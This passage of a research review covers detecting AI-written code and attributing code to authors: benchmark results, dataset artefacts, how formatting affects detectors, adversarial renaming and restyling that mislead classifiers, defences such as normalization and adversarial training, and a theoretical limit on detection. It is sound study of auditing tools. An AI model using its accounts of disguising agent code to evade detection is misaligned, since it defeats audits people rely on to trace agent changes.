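None of the six zero-shot methods caught more than 1% of the AI-written files, which is what flagging files at random would catch. The token score and DroidDetect have almost the same ROC AUC, but the token score catches 12 percentage points more of the AI-written files from the familiar models. These two measures can differ because ROC AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no auditor would use.

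The detector with a classification layer uses the same language model as the token score but does noticeably worse, especially on new models. Much of the token score's success therefore seems to come from comparing two predictions.

The false-positive rate also stayed low on new human code. Xu and colleagues fixed a threshold in advance and applied it to 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. The token score flagged 0.60% of them as AI-generated, ranging from zero in several less common languages to 1.88% in Objective-C. This is far better than the results on AICD Bench, probably because the human files in the training set also came from public repositories rather than algorithm problems.

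Much of the recall depends on comments. When Xu and colleagues left comments out of the calculation, the token score's average ROC AUC fell only from 0.838 to 0.802, but its average recall fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. These averages are lower than the figures in the table because they include files that AI models had only partly written. The detector would probably miss more AI-written code in a project with few comments.

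Recall did not carry over to other benchmarks. On DroidCollection, the detector with the highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate caught 14.5% of the AI samples. This variant scores each line from its token probabilities and averages the scores. After the researchers retrained it on DroidCollection's training set, it caught 94.0%. More than half of the benchmark's AI samples are revisions of human code or deliberately disguised, which makes them harder to detect, but this alone does not explain the low recall, because the retrained detector was tested on the same samples. Recalibrating the threshold would not have helped either, because the researchers had already set it using DroidCollection's human samples.

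Retraining helped less on AICD Bench, where the test data differ from the training data by design. Even after retraining, the token score's ROC AUC was 0.829.

### Learning the dataset

These failures probably happen because a classifier learns any difference between its two sets of examples, whether or not it relates to authorship. Some of these differences are accidents of how the dataset was built. In the SemEval training data, Yotkova and colleagues noticed about 5,000 samples in which the name of the programming language, such as `python`, stood alone on a line before the code. Chatbots add such labels when they format code for display. A rule that flagged only these samples scored 0.05 higher in macro F1 than labeling every sample human. The rule would be useless in an audit, because a stray `python` at the top of a file stops the program from running, so a programmer would remove it.

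Length is a subtler example. Pordanesh and colleagues compared the human and AI solutions to each task. On the programming exercises, the difference in length between Claude's solutions and the human ones had an effect size of 0.97, where 1 would mean that the difference went the same way in every pair. A detector could do well on those samples by counting lines. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPTSniffer also had an F1 score of 0.97 on GPT-4o's solutions to the GitHub tasks, where there was almost no consistent difference in length (an effect size of 0.06).

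The AI may also have had less information than the human author. One of the GitHub functions calculates a checksum, a short code that identifies a file's contents. The human version returns to the start of the file before and after reading it, and converts text to bytes where necessary. GPT-4o's version omits both steps, which were not mentioned in the description it received. A classifier trained on many such pairs might learn to label simple functions as AI-written. In a real project, an agent could have read the surrounding code to find out what the function needed to do.

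Some of the AI code in these datasets fails tests, so a programmer would have fixed it or thrown it away before it reached a repository. When Pordanesh and colleagues tested the three models' solutions to 25 of the exercises, the solutions passed between 24% and 52% of the time.

A classifier can also learn a real difference between people and AI that exists only in one setting. Contest programmers are in a hurry and seldom explain their code, so an explanatory comment in a contest entry is decent evidence that an AI wrote it. Maintainers of shared libraries routinely write such comments, so a detector trained on contest code may mistake a well-documented library for AI-generated code.

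Orel and colleagues found signs of this when they examined which tokens most influenced the encoders. The encoders relied heavily on contest templates such as `class Solution`, and in other kinds of code, comment markers and words like "summary" often led them to label human code as AI-generated. Having people and AI solve the same tasks, as Pordanesh and colleagues did, removes differences in subject matter but does not solve this problem, because both solutions still belong to the same setting.

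Some features carry over well to new data but are weak predictors. When Yotkova and colleagues combined their two comment features with a measure of how many syntax errors occur near the end of a sample, the macro F1 was 0.65 on the validation set and 0.64 on the test set. The score barely fell in the new setting, but it was already low, and a detector like this would be wrong far too often to support a claim about any particular commit.

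Xu and colleagues tried to avoid known pitfalls by using several AI models, to dilute the quirks of any one, and by ensuring that no repository had files in both the training and test sets. A classifier given only file length had a ROC AUC of about 0.56 on files written entirely by AI, so length was a weak signal. They still conclude from the effect of retraining that most of what separates human from AI code in AICD Bench and DroidCollection is specific to how each benchmark was made. To get results like those of the retrained classifiers, an auditor would need labelled human and agent code from the same project or a very similar one.

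### Naming the model

Working out which AI wrote a piece of code is harder still. In AICD Bench, a detector chooses between human code and 11 families of AI models, such as Qwen and Llama. The best encoder had a macro F1 of 0.33. It recognised 99.6% of the human samples and 81% of those from OpenAI, but only 7% of those from DeepSeek. It mistook 48% of the StarCoder samples for human code; StarCoder models are trained mostly on open-source code written by people. OpenAI's samples may have been easier to recognise because they came from only two closely related models.

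Detectors have particular trouble with code from new models in a family represented in the training data. When the samples came from models absent from that data, the average macro F1 across detectors fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

The SemEval competition set a similar task with ten families. Skurla and colleagues scored 0.40, and Ispas and Nisioi scored 0.42. Chauhan and Nur's first attempt had a macro F1 of 0.086. Its accuracy was 88.4% because it labeled almost every sample human-written, and 88.4% of the samples were. Giving more weight to the rarer classes in training raised macro F1 to 0.345 and lowered accuracy to 78.7%.

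## What does reformatting remove, and what survives it?

The most useful cues in Nirob and colleagues' detector were indentation and blank lines, and anyone can change both by running a formatter. Many projects run one on every change, so a detector that depends mainly on layout would be of little use there. Reformatting should have little effect on a detector that depends on names, comments and structure.

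### One function before and after Black

This function averages the temperature readings for one city, written as a programmer in a hurry might type it:

```python
def city_mean(rows, city):
  vals = []

  for r in rows:
    # blank readings break the average
    if r['city']==city and r['temp']!='':
      vals.append( float(r['temp']) )
  return sum(vals)/len(vals)
```

Black turns it into this:

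```python
def city_mean(rows, city):
    vals = []

    for r in rows:
        # blank readings break the average
        if r["city"] == city and r["temp"] != "":
            vals.append(float(r["temp"]))
    return sum(vals) / len(vals)
```

Here are some features that a classifier might measure:

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leading spaces per non-blank line | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Blank lines, as a share of all lines | 22.2% | 12.5% |
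| Strings in single quotes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average length of non-blank lines, in characters | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Longest line, in characters | 41 | 49 |
| Comment lines, as a share of all lines | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Names | `city_mean`, `rows`, `city`, `vals`, `r` | the same |
| Wording of the comment | "blank readings break the average" | the same |
| Depth of the syntax tree, from the function down to the key `"temp"` | 8 levels | 8 levels |
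| Way of building the list | `for` loop with `append` | the same |

Black did not change the comment's wording, but the share of comment lines rose because the total line count now includes one fewer blank line. A feature can therefore change even when the habit it is meant to measure does not.

Indentation reflects both the programmer's habits and how deeply the code is nested. Black changes the programmer's two spaces per level to four, which hides the habit. But the `append` line is still three levels deep and still has three times as many leading spaces as the `return` line. A classifier that counts leading spaces therefore partly measures nesting depth, which formatting preserves.

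Black also preserves some of the original layout, so formatted code still shows where its author tends to leave blank lines inside a function. Black reduces two blank lines there to one, but it keeps single blank lines and doesn't add one where the author left none.

### Recognising programmers in formatted code

*Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* measures how these changes affect authorship attribution. The researchers started with 700 Python files by 70 Google Code Jam contestants, who had each solved the same ten problems. Formatters can't parse code with syntax errors, which 63 of the files had (some were C programs with a Python file name). The researchers therefore dropped the 11 contestants who had written those files, leaving 59 authors and 590 files.

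They then made two altered copies of the collection. In one copy, Black lengthened the average file from 62 lines to 68. In the other, Python Minifier cut it from 62 lines to 25. Python Minifier makes programs as small as possible by removing spaces and comments, joining lines and shortening names.

The classifier was a neural network based on code2vec, which represents a file as pairs of tokens and the paths that connect them in a syntax tree. In `result = a + b`, for example, one path leads up from the equals sign to the assignment, then down through the addition to `a`. The researchers took these paths from a concrete syntax tree, which keeps punctuation that an abstract syntax tree discards. They left out comments so that the network could not recognise people by their prose. For each file, they gave the network a random sample of up to 200 paths.

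For each version of the collection, they trained a new network and tuned its settings again. Six of each author's files went into training, two helped to choose the settings, and two were for the test. For comparison, they also trained a network on ASTs of the original files. The networks identified the right author this often:

| Code | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Original | 67.86% |
| After Black | 52.68% |
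| After minification | 50.00% |
| Original, ASTs only | 51.00% |
| Guessing | 1.69% |

Formatting the code with Black lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, but it was still 31 times better than guessing. That accuracy is close to what the classifier achieved with ASTs alone. The researchers infer that formatting cancels the benefit of including concrete syntax but leaves deeper habits intact.

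That may be right, but the test is too small to establish it. There were 118 test files, two for each of 59 authors, so each file is worth 0.85 percentage points. The drop after Black amounts to about 18 files, which is unlikely to be luck. But the gap between Black and minification is only about three files, and between Black and the ASTs about two. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times because the choice of paths was random, and they got comparable results each time, but repeating it doesn't add authors or problems.

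It is also unclear which of Black's changes caused the loss. The researchers attribute it to layout, but their parser, Tree-sitter, creates nodes for brackets, quote marks and semicolons, not for spaces or blank lines. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from punctuation that Black standardises, and a classifier that measured indentation directly might lose more.

The network was not especially strong. The random forest of Bogomolov and colleagues, which scored 95.9% on the original 70 contestants, might detect more individual style in formatted code than this network did, so 52.68% is not an upper limit for formatted code.

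Training a new classifier for each condition shows how much information about the author remains in formatted code, but not how well a classifier trained on unformatted code works when it is applied to formatted code. An auditor could face that situation if a project adopted Black in March and all of the labelled examples were older. The old classifier might do much worse than 52.68%, because every file would have the same quote marks and spacing, whoever wrote it. The auditor can easily fix this by running Black over the old examples and training again, and the published figure is more relevant to an auditor who does so.

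Earlier evidence on house styles suggested the same thing. Kurtukova, Romanov and Shelupanov found in 2020 that programmers were harder to recognise in projects with strict coding guidelines, such as the Linux kernel. But those projects may differ from others in many other ways, which makes the result harder to interpret than a comparison of the same files before and after formatting.

### AI-code detectors without layout

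Oedingen, Engelhardt and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI-written code in *ChatGPT Code Detection* (2024). They collected Python programming problems with human solutions from before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, solve the same problems. They kept only solutions that passed the tests, with equal numbers of human and AI solutions for each problem, which left about 31,400 samples. No problem appeared in both the training and test sets.

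One of their classifiers used seven simple counts, covering spaces, blank lines, punctuation and the longest line. Another used the frequencies of tokens, with more weight on tokens that occur in few samples. Both used XGBoost. The researchers trained and tested each classifier on the original code, then did the same with code that had gone through Black:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, after Black |
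|---|---:|---:|
| Seven counts, mostly of layout | 88.5% | 80.3% |
| Token frequencies | 98.3% | 94.0% |

Oedingen and colleagues conclude that formatting is not the key difference between human and AI code, and these figures support that conclusion, since most of the signal survived in both cases. The researchers also call the loss slight, but that is harder to accept for an audit. The token classifier's error rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0%. Its precision and recall imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 2% to 6%, so nearly three times as many human programmers would be falsely accused.

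Counts of spaces and blank lines still worked well after Black reformatted the code. As in the temperature function, these counts also reflect what the code does. Deeply nested code has more leading spaces in any layout, and longer programs have more punctuation. Black also leaves many of the author's blank lines in place.

Nirob and colleagues did not reformat their code, so their evidence about layout is indirect. It comes from feature importance in a random forest, where each branch uses a test chosen to separate human from AI samples. A feature's importance is the average amount by which its tests reduce the mixing of the two classes. By this measure, indentation and blank lines ranked above the depth of the syntax tree.

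This ranking shows which features the forest used when all of them were available, not how well it would do without layout. If two features carry much the same information, the forest may use one heavily and hardly use the other, even if the second could replace the first. Leading spaces and tree depth overlap like this, since both increase with nesting. To find out how much the detector needs layout, Nirob and colleagues would have had to train it without the layout features or test it on reformatted code.

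Xu and colleagues tested the role of layout in two ways. They first trained a simple linear classifier, which they call a probe, to see how well a detector could do with layout alone. It used nine measurements: the average, spread, maximum and number of distinct levels of indentation; the shares of lines that were blank, indented with tabs or ended in stray spaces; the longest run of blank lines; and the number of lines. They trained the probe on the same files as their other detectors.

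They then removed layout from the test files and ran their own detector on them without retraining it. A light version removed spaces at the ends of lines and reduced each run of blank lines to one. A severe version also deleted all indentation and blank lines, and shrank every other run of spaces or tabs to a single space. Neither version changed any visible character. The severe version breaks Python programs, whose meaning depends on indentation, but the detector can still process them because it reads a file as text and doesn't run it.

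The table gives the ROC AUC for each of their six sets of AI-written or partly AI-written files, compared with the same human files:

| How AI produced the test files | Layout-only probe | Detector, original layout | Detector, layout erased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrote the file from a specification | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.925 |
| The same, with AI models absent from training | 0.643 | 0.968 | 0.941 |
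| Rewrote a human file that it could see | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.914 |
| Completed a file that a person began | 0.539 | 0.711 | 0.675 |
| Reworked parts of a human file | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| Filled gaps in a human file | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.838 | 0.802 |

Layout alone did only a little better than guessing, and erasing it lowered the detector's ROC AUC by 3.5 points on average (one point is 0.01). The light treatment lowered it by only one point. The detector had never seen code without indentation in training, so some of the larger drop may have occurred because the text was unfamiliar. Training a version on such text might recover part of the loss.

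### Why the studies disagree

The probe's score is a ceiling only for linear classifiers, which give each measurement a fixed weight and add them up, although Xu and colleagues call it a ceiling on what layout can contribute. A random forest can learn that tabs are suspicious only in short files, or that an indentation of exactly four spaces differs from both two and eight. They acknowledge that tree-based classifiers can extract somewhat more from the same nine measurements. The average score of 0.60 also includes files that people had largely written, and the probe scored about 0.65 on files that AI had written in full.

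These differences probably don't account for the whole gap between 0.65 and the 0.995 that Nirob and colleagues' forest achieved, even though the forest also used names and structure. The choice of files probably matters more. Xu and colleagues paired each human file, taken from a public repository, with an AI counterpart. Nirob and colleagues did not pair their samples in this way, so their forest could also have used layout to identify where a sample came from.

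Pairing can't be the only explanation, because Oedingen and colleagues also had people and AI solve the same problems, and seven crude counts still gave 88.5% accuracy. Their human code came from programming exercises and contests, which don't reward neat spacing. In public repositories, many people already use a formatter or follow a style guide, so their layout looks more like an AI's. If this is the main reason, layout would be a weaker signal when the human programmers are tidier, and weakest in well-run projects, which are also the most likely to want an audit. Running Nirob and colleagues' forest on Xu and colleagues' files would test this directly.

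### Comments survive, and much of the recall depends on them

A 3.5-point drop in ROC AUC can come with a much larger drop in recall. Leaving out comments lowered the ROC AUC of Xu and colleagues' detector by 3.5 points, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%.

Losing layout could have a similar effect on recall, or hardly any. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of erasing layout only in ROC AUC, so their results can't show which.

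Comments alone gave a ROC AUC of 0.787 and a recall of 22.9%. A stricter version of the opposite test, which counted only code tokens, gave a ROC AUC of 0.744 and a recall of 6.4%. So the code itself contains some signal, but too little to detect much at a low false-positive rate.

Black keeps the wording of comments, so this evidence survives formatting. But a person can delete every comment in a file in a few seconds, and minifiers do so automatically. The researchers in the human attribution experiment removed comments from the start, so its 52.68% result understates what an analyst could do with formatted code that still had its comments.

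### What formatting first can guarantee

Formatting every file before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use, makes the detector completely immune to some changes of layout. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) calls this "normalize-and-predict" and sets out what it guarantees.

Let x be a file, N(x) its formatted version, and f the detector, so that the detector's verdict is f(N(x)). Suppose that someone changes x into x′ by an edit that the formatter undoes. Then N(x′) = N(x), and therefore

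f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

The detector gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. This is true of any deterministic detector, whatever features it uses.

The guarantee covers only edits that the formatter undoes. Black reverses a switch to single quotes or two-space indentation. It does not remove a single blank line added in the middle of a function, so that line could still change the verdict of a detector that uses Black. The guarantee also doesn't cover renaming a variable or replacing a loop. The auditor has to use the same version of the formatter with the same settings every time, since a new version may lay out the same code differently.

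Being immune to an edit is also not the same as being accurate. A detector that calls every file human is immune to every edit and useless. Wang and colleagues therefore also work out the best accuracy that remains possible. They group together all the files that the permitted edits connect, directly or through other files. A detector that those edits can't affect has to give every file in a group the same verdict, and the best choice is whichever label is more common in the group. Its accuracy is then

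best accuracy = Σ_C max_l Σ_{x in C} P(x, l)

Here C is a group, l is a label (human or AI), and P(x, l) is the share of all files that have the form x and the label l. The formula takes the share of files with the more common label in each group and adds these shares together.

Suppose there are 100 copies of a function that differ only in whether they use tabs or spaces, with these invented origins:

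| Layout | Human | AI | Best verdict | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Tabs | 30 | 5 | Human | 30 |
| Spaces | 20 | 45 | AI | 45 |
| After formatting | 50 | 50 | Either | 50 |

A detector that uses the layout gets 75 of the 100 right. After formatting, all 100 copies are identical, and no detector can get more than 50 right on average. Immunity to reformatting therefore means 25 fewer correct verdicts here. If AI had written only 15 of the 65 copies with spaces, the best verdict would have been "human" for both layouts, and formatting would not have reduced accuracy. Combining groups can lower the best possible accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it.

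The same point holds in terms of entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind information gain. If A is the author, then

H(A | N(x)) ≥ H(A | x)

On average, a formatted file leaves at least as much uncertainty about its author as the original did. A larger model or more training data can help a detector make better use of what remains, but neither can recover whether the author used tabs or spaces once every file has spaces.

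Real detectors fall far short of the best possible one, however, and removing distracting information can improve them. Erasing layout slightly improved Xu and colleagues' results on files where AI had filled gaps, from 0.601 to 0.619, and they suspect that indentation was noise. Layout habits also differ between projects, so a detector that doesn't use them may work better on code from other projects.

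Some researchers therefore clean up code before classifying it. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* describes a detector that receives code with tabs converted to spaces, trailing spaces removed, and long runs of blank lines shortened. This is close to the light treatment that lowered the score of Xu and colleagues' detector by one point, and it still leaves differences in the number of spaces per indentation level. During training, the researchers also delete the comments from a random 10% of samples so that the detector does not rely on them completely.

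Some differences between models can survive a stronger treatment. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) compared AI models' solutions to short Python exercises after deleting comments and type annotations, replacing local names with generic ones, and regenerating the code from its AST. A trained classifier still identified which of two models had written a solution 58% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 74% to 100% for the original code and 50% for guessing. These figures exclude exercises for which the two solutions had become identical, where no classifier could do better than guess. For three pairs of models, such exercises made up 26% to 33% of the total.

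### When a project formats everything

Some projects run a formatter before each commit, or refuse pull requests whose code is not in the standard format. An auditor who reads such a project's repository never sees the layout that the person or agent originally produced, so a detector's accuracy on unformatted code is irrelevant. The auditor should train and test the detector on formatted code, and expect results like those in the right-hand columns of the tables above.

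Automatic formatting affects everyone's code equally, but optional formatting can create false alarms. If a detector has learned from contest code to associate tidy spacing with AI, code from a programmer whose editor runs Black on every save might look more machine-written than code from a colleague who doesn't use it. The experiments with Black did not measure this risk, because the researchers formatted everybody's code and trained new classifiers on the result. An auditor could measure it by running the detector on code written before AI assistants existed, then formatting that code and running the detector again. Any additional flags would be false alarms caused by the formatting.

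Formatting also changes which lines appear in a commit. If an agent corrects one line and then runs Black on a file that nobody has formatted before, the diff may contain hundreds of lines that a person wrote and the agent only re-spaced. A detector that treats all added lines as one sample would mostly score the person's names, comments and structure. The auditor can avoid this by formatting both versions of the file before comparing them, which leaves only the agent's correction in the diff.

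## How far can deliberate changes of style mislead a classifier, and which defences help?

A formatter mainly changes layout and treats everyone's code alike. People and agents can also change names, comments and structure, usually for ordinary reasons. A programmer who accepts a function from an agent may rename a variable or simplify a loop before committing it. A user may ask an agent to follow the project's house style so that the new code resembles the existing code. Occasionally, someone changes code to hide who wrote it or to make it look like another person's work.

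Only this last kind of change is adversarial, meaning intended to mislead. But any of these kinds of change can alter a classifier's output, whatever the reason for it. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a detector called CodeGPTSensor. The detector classified a function as AI-written with 99.99% confidence, then as human-written with 99.95% confidence after someone renamed one loop variable. An auditor therefore needs a robust classifier even if nobody in the project is trying to deceive anyone.

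### Hiding a style and imitating one

In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) cut the accuracy of two attribution methods, including the 2015 method of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, from over 88% to 1% on code by 204 programmers. They could also induce false attributions.

False attributions matter more to an audit than missed ones. If an agent's commit passes as human, the list of agent-made changes is incomplete, but the auditor has accused nobody and may still find the commit another way. Imitation can lead the auditor to blame an innocent person. Quiring and colleagues mention a malware developer who adopts another programmer's style to shift the blame. Imitation also weakens correct attributions, since anyone whose style matches can reply that somebody copied it.

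An AI-code detector labels code as either human or AI-written, so AI code that evades it passes as human. Flagging human code as AI-written is the more harmful error, and an edit not meant to mislead can cause that too.

### Rewriting programs to a standard form

One defence is to undo the changes before classifying the code. Wang and colleagues designed "normalize-and-predict" to do this. Before both training and prediction, a program rewrites the C++ code into a standard form. It turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop, splits compound conditions and deletes unused variables, among other things. It stops when none of its rules apply. The rules cover 35 of the 42 kinds of change that Quiring and colleagues used.

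The researchers tested this on the same 204 programmers, who had all solved the same eight contest problems. They trained on seven problems and tested on the eighth, using the 2015 random forest and a newer neural network. The classifiers identified the right author this often:

| Test files | Forest | Forest, standard form | Network | Network, standard form |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 90.4% | 76.1% | 88.4% | 78.7% |
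| Altered, all 42 kinds of change | 0.8% | 70.2% | 0.9% | 71.5% |
| Altered, only the 7 kinds not covered | 10.2% | 37.3% | 21.1% | 49.9% |

The defence works well against changes that the rules cover, but it more than doubles the forest's error rate on unaltered files, from 9.6% to 23.9%. Like formatting, it also removes real differences between programmers. Going by the first two rows, the standard form reduces the forest's overall errors only if more than about 17% of files have been disguised, and the network's only if more than about 12% have. Deliberate disguise is probably much rarer than that in an ordinary software project.

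The last row shows what happens if the adversary knows the rules and uses changes they don't cover, such as renaming. Wang and colleagues left names alone because changing them can obscure who wrote the code, so an imitator who knows a programmer's naming habits can still copy those habits.

Rewriting the whole collection took less than 12 hours, about as long as training the classifiers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered programs that keep their original labels. This took more than 20 days, even with a simplified search for alterations, and the resulting network identified only 25.1% of the fully altered files.

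### Training on varied styles

In *RoPGen*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) made adversarial training more effective. They rewrote each training program in the styles of the other authors but kept the true author's label, so that the network had to learn habits that survive the rewriting. They also made smaller random changes to the programs and trained parts of the network separately on these versions, so that it didn't depend on a single set of cues.

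The researchers applied the defence to two neural networks, one that reads a program's tokens and one that uses paths through its syntax tree. The test data were contest and GitHub code in C, C++ and Java. On average across all tests, the defence cut the success rate of attempts to imitate a particular author from 28.4% to 5.7%, and of attempts to hide the author from 65.2% to 24.2%.

These averages combine two kinds of alteration. Some copy an author's measured habits without consulting the classifier. Others come from a search that tries out changes on the classifier and keeps the ones that help. For the token network on contest C++, the success rates were very different:

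| Alteration | Without RoPGen | With RoPGen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation by copying habits | 43.9% | 3.4% |
| Imitation by searching, up to 3 changes | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Hiding by copying habits | 94.8% | 15.0% |
| Hiding by searching, up to 3 changes | 87.7% | 58.3% |

RoPGen nearly eliminated imitation by copying but hardly affected imitation by searching. When the search could make up to five changes, imitation succeeded 38.8% of the time without RoPGen and 37.7% with it. The difference is probably because the network had trained on programs with copied styles. When Li and colleagues left those programs out of the training set, imitation by copying succeeded 25.0% of the time instead of 3.4%. An auditor could make the search harder by keeping the classifier and its scores private, although people accused on the basis of a score might reasonably ask to examine both.

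On unaltered code, the defence raised the token network's average accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, perhaps because the network had more examples to learn from, but lowered the path network's by 6.5 points. On unaltered contest C++, the path network's accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 67.6%. Training it on that data took 98 minutes instead of about one, but classifying a file took almost the same time as before.

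### Training on edited AI code

Yin and colleagues used adversarial training to improve the detector CodeGPTSensor. Their program renames identifiers and changes the structure of each function to generate variants, then selects those that mislead a detector while keeping the function's meaning and changing as little as possible. They then trained CodeGPTSensor for one more pass over the original and altered functions together, and called the result CodeGPTSensor+.

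The table compares the two detectors on the original test functions and on altered ones. The accuracies are from the paper, and the false-positive rates are calculated from its figures for accuracy, precision and recall.

| Test functions | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | False positives, old | False positives, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Java, original | 96.7% | 97.0% | 4% | 3% |
| Java, altered | 32.5% | 94.4% | 4% | 13% |
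| Python, original | 99.2% | 99.2% | 1% | 1% |
| Python, altered | 26.0% | 96.9% | over 99% | 4% |

In Java, the old detector missed 93.5% of the altered AI functions, while in Python it flagged almost every altered human function as AI-written. These alterations were selected to mislead a detector, so ordinary edits would cause fewer errors on average. But the results show that small changes can cause false accusations as well as misses.

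Retraining corrected most of these errors without reducing accuracy on the original functions. But the retrained detector still flagged about 13% of the altered human-written Java functions, roughly four times its rate on unaltered ones. An auditor who looked only at the 94.4% accuracy would miss this higher rate.

Both detectors were tested on the same altered functions, so the comparison doesn't show how well the new one would handle changes chosen specifically to mislead it. Yin and colleagues also trained detectors on alterations from four programs, including their own. A detector generally did best against alterations from the program that had supplied its training data. The alterations don't include larger edits that programmers often make, such as splitting a function in two or switching to an outside library. All of the AI code came from an April 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the results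 are weak evidence about current agents.

### Training on samples made to look human

A model's code can be restyled after it is written, but the model can also be made to write in a different style from the start. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) produced samples of this second kind in two ways in *Droid*, the paper that introduced the DroidCollection benchmark. They asked models to write as a person would, and they trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on 157,000 pairs, each with a human and an AI answer to the same request, to prefer the human answer. Each method supplied about half of the samples.

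The next table shows how many of these disguised samples each detector caught and how many human samples it wrongly flagged. The last column is 100% minus the share of human samples the detector correctly identified as human.

| Detector | Disguised AI samples caught | Human samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 10% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 48% | 16% |
| GPTSniffer | 49% | 35% |
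| M4, built for prose | 73% | 60% |
| GPTSniffer, retrained on DroidCollection | 55% | 3% |
| M4, retrained on DroidCollection | 67% | 9% |
| DroidDetect, larger version | 92% | 2% |

M4 flagged 73% of the disguised samples, but it also flagged most of the human code (last column), so the 73% is weak evidence that it could recognise disguised code. GPTZero flagged human code more often than disguised AI code.

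Orel and colleagues credit DroidDetect's result to training on disguised samples, and conclude that a modest number of them is enough. But the detectors also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the samples. The test samples were made with the same methods as the training samples, which probably made them easier to catch. Most of the AI code came from models the researchers could run themselves, because commercial models were expensive to run. They left newer reasoning models for later work.

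These samples are also the closest evidence on requests to follow a house style, since half of them came from instructions about how to write. But an instruction to write like a person is vague. An agent that has read a project's style guide and a hundred of its files has much more to imitate, and none of these experiments tested such an agent.

### How language models hold up

Dipongkor and colleagues trained language models to recognise programmers, with no special defence against changes of style, and tested them on altered solutions to LeetCode problems. GPT-4o applied 28 kinds of change, one at a time, to each of 4,072 solutions that at least one model had attributed correctly. The researchers submitted the 114,016 results to LeetCode to check that they still worked. Only 42% did, and 35,498 remained after further checks. Newer AI models would probably break fewer programs.

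The altered solutions misled the models this often:

| Model | Parameters | Misled |
|---|---:|---:|
| ContraBERT (two versions) | 125 million | 15.7% and 16.6% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.9% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.7% |
| Older path-based network | not given | 42.2% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.6% |

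DeepSeek-Coder was the most accurate model on unaltered LeetCode code, but it was easier to mislead than any other language model except Code Llama. It was still easier to mislead than the smaller models when the researchers used only solutions that every model had attributed correctly. Code Llama may have done badly because the researchers lacked the computer memory to retrain it fully.

To explain the pattern, Dipongkor and colleagues measured how much each model relied on different parts of the code, such as comments, names, keywords and operators. The smallest models relied on many parts about equally. The larger ones and the path-based network relied heavily on a few, so a single change was more likely to remove the evidence they used. This explanation covers only single changes, and several together could affect the smaller models too.

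The ContraBERT models were slightly more robust than the models they were based on. During pre-training, they had learned to give similar embeddings to versions of a program that differ in names or statement order. This resembles the adversarial training in RoPGen, but it happens before the model sees any examples labelled by author.

The classifiers did much worse against an adversary with inside knowledge. The researchers also used a program called ALERT, which chooses new variable names using the language model underlying the classifier. It misled five of the classifiers 67% to 80% of the time, while GPT-4o's renaming, done without access to that model, misled the same five 18% to 25% of the time. Many published classifiers are built on freely available models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an adversary lacks this knowledge.

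### A limit on every detector

All of these defences help a classifier make better use of the differences between two styles, but no classifier can completely separate styles that overlap. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a given overlap limits a detector. Their paper is about prose, but the proof applies equally to code.

Let H be the distribution of human-written samples, which gives the probability of every possible sample, and let M be the same for AI-written ones. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set A of samples:

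TV = max_A |M(A) − H(A)|

(With infinitely many possible samples, the maximum becomes a least upper bound.)

Suppose that a function can take only three forms, with these invented frequencies:

| Form | Human | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loop | 50% | 30% |
| Single expression | 30% | 30% |
| Call to a library | 20% | 40% |

The set with the largest difference contains only the library calls, which make up 40% of AI functions and 20% of human ones, so TV is 0.2. It would be 0 if the two columns were the same, and 1 if people and AI never used the same form.

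A detector flags some set of samples. Its recall is the probability of that set under M, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under H. Recall can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also explains. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human samples can catch at most 21% of AI samples. Applying this limit at every threshold gives a limit on the ROC AUC:

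AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Even the best detector may not reach it. In the example with three forms, the best possible ranking has a ROC AUC of 0.63.

The same inequality also gives a lower bound on how different human and AI code are. The token-score detector of Xu and colleagues caught 79.4% of AI-written files at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the TV for those files was at least about 0.78. DroidDetect caught 92% of the disguised samples and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, which puts the TV at about 0.90 or more. The disguised samples were therefore still very different from human code, but the older detectors had failed to use those differences.

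These estimates apply to the code in each benchmark. A five-line commit contains less evidence than a whole file, and an agent that follows a project's conventions closely would lower the TV further. Sadasivan and colleagues expect the TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, but their formula doesn't predict how far or how fast.

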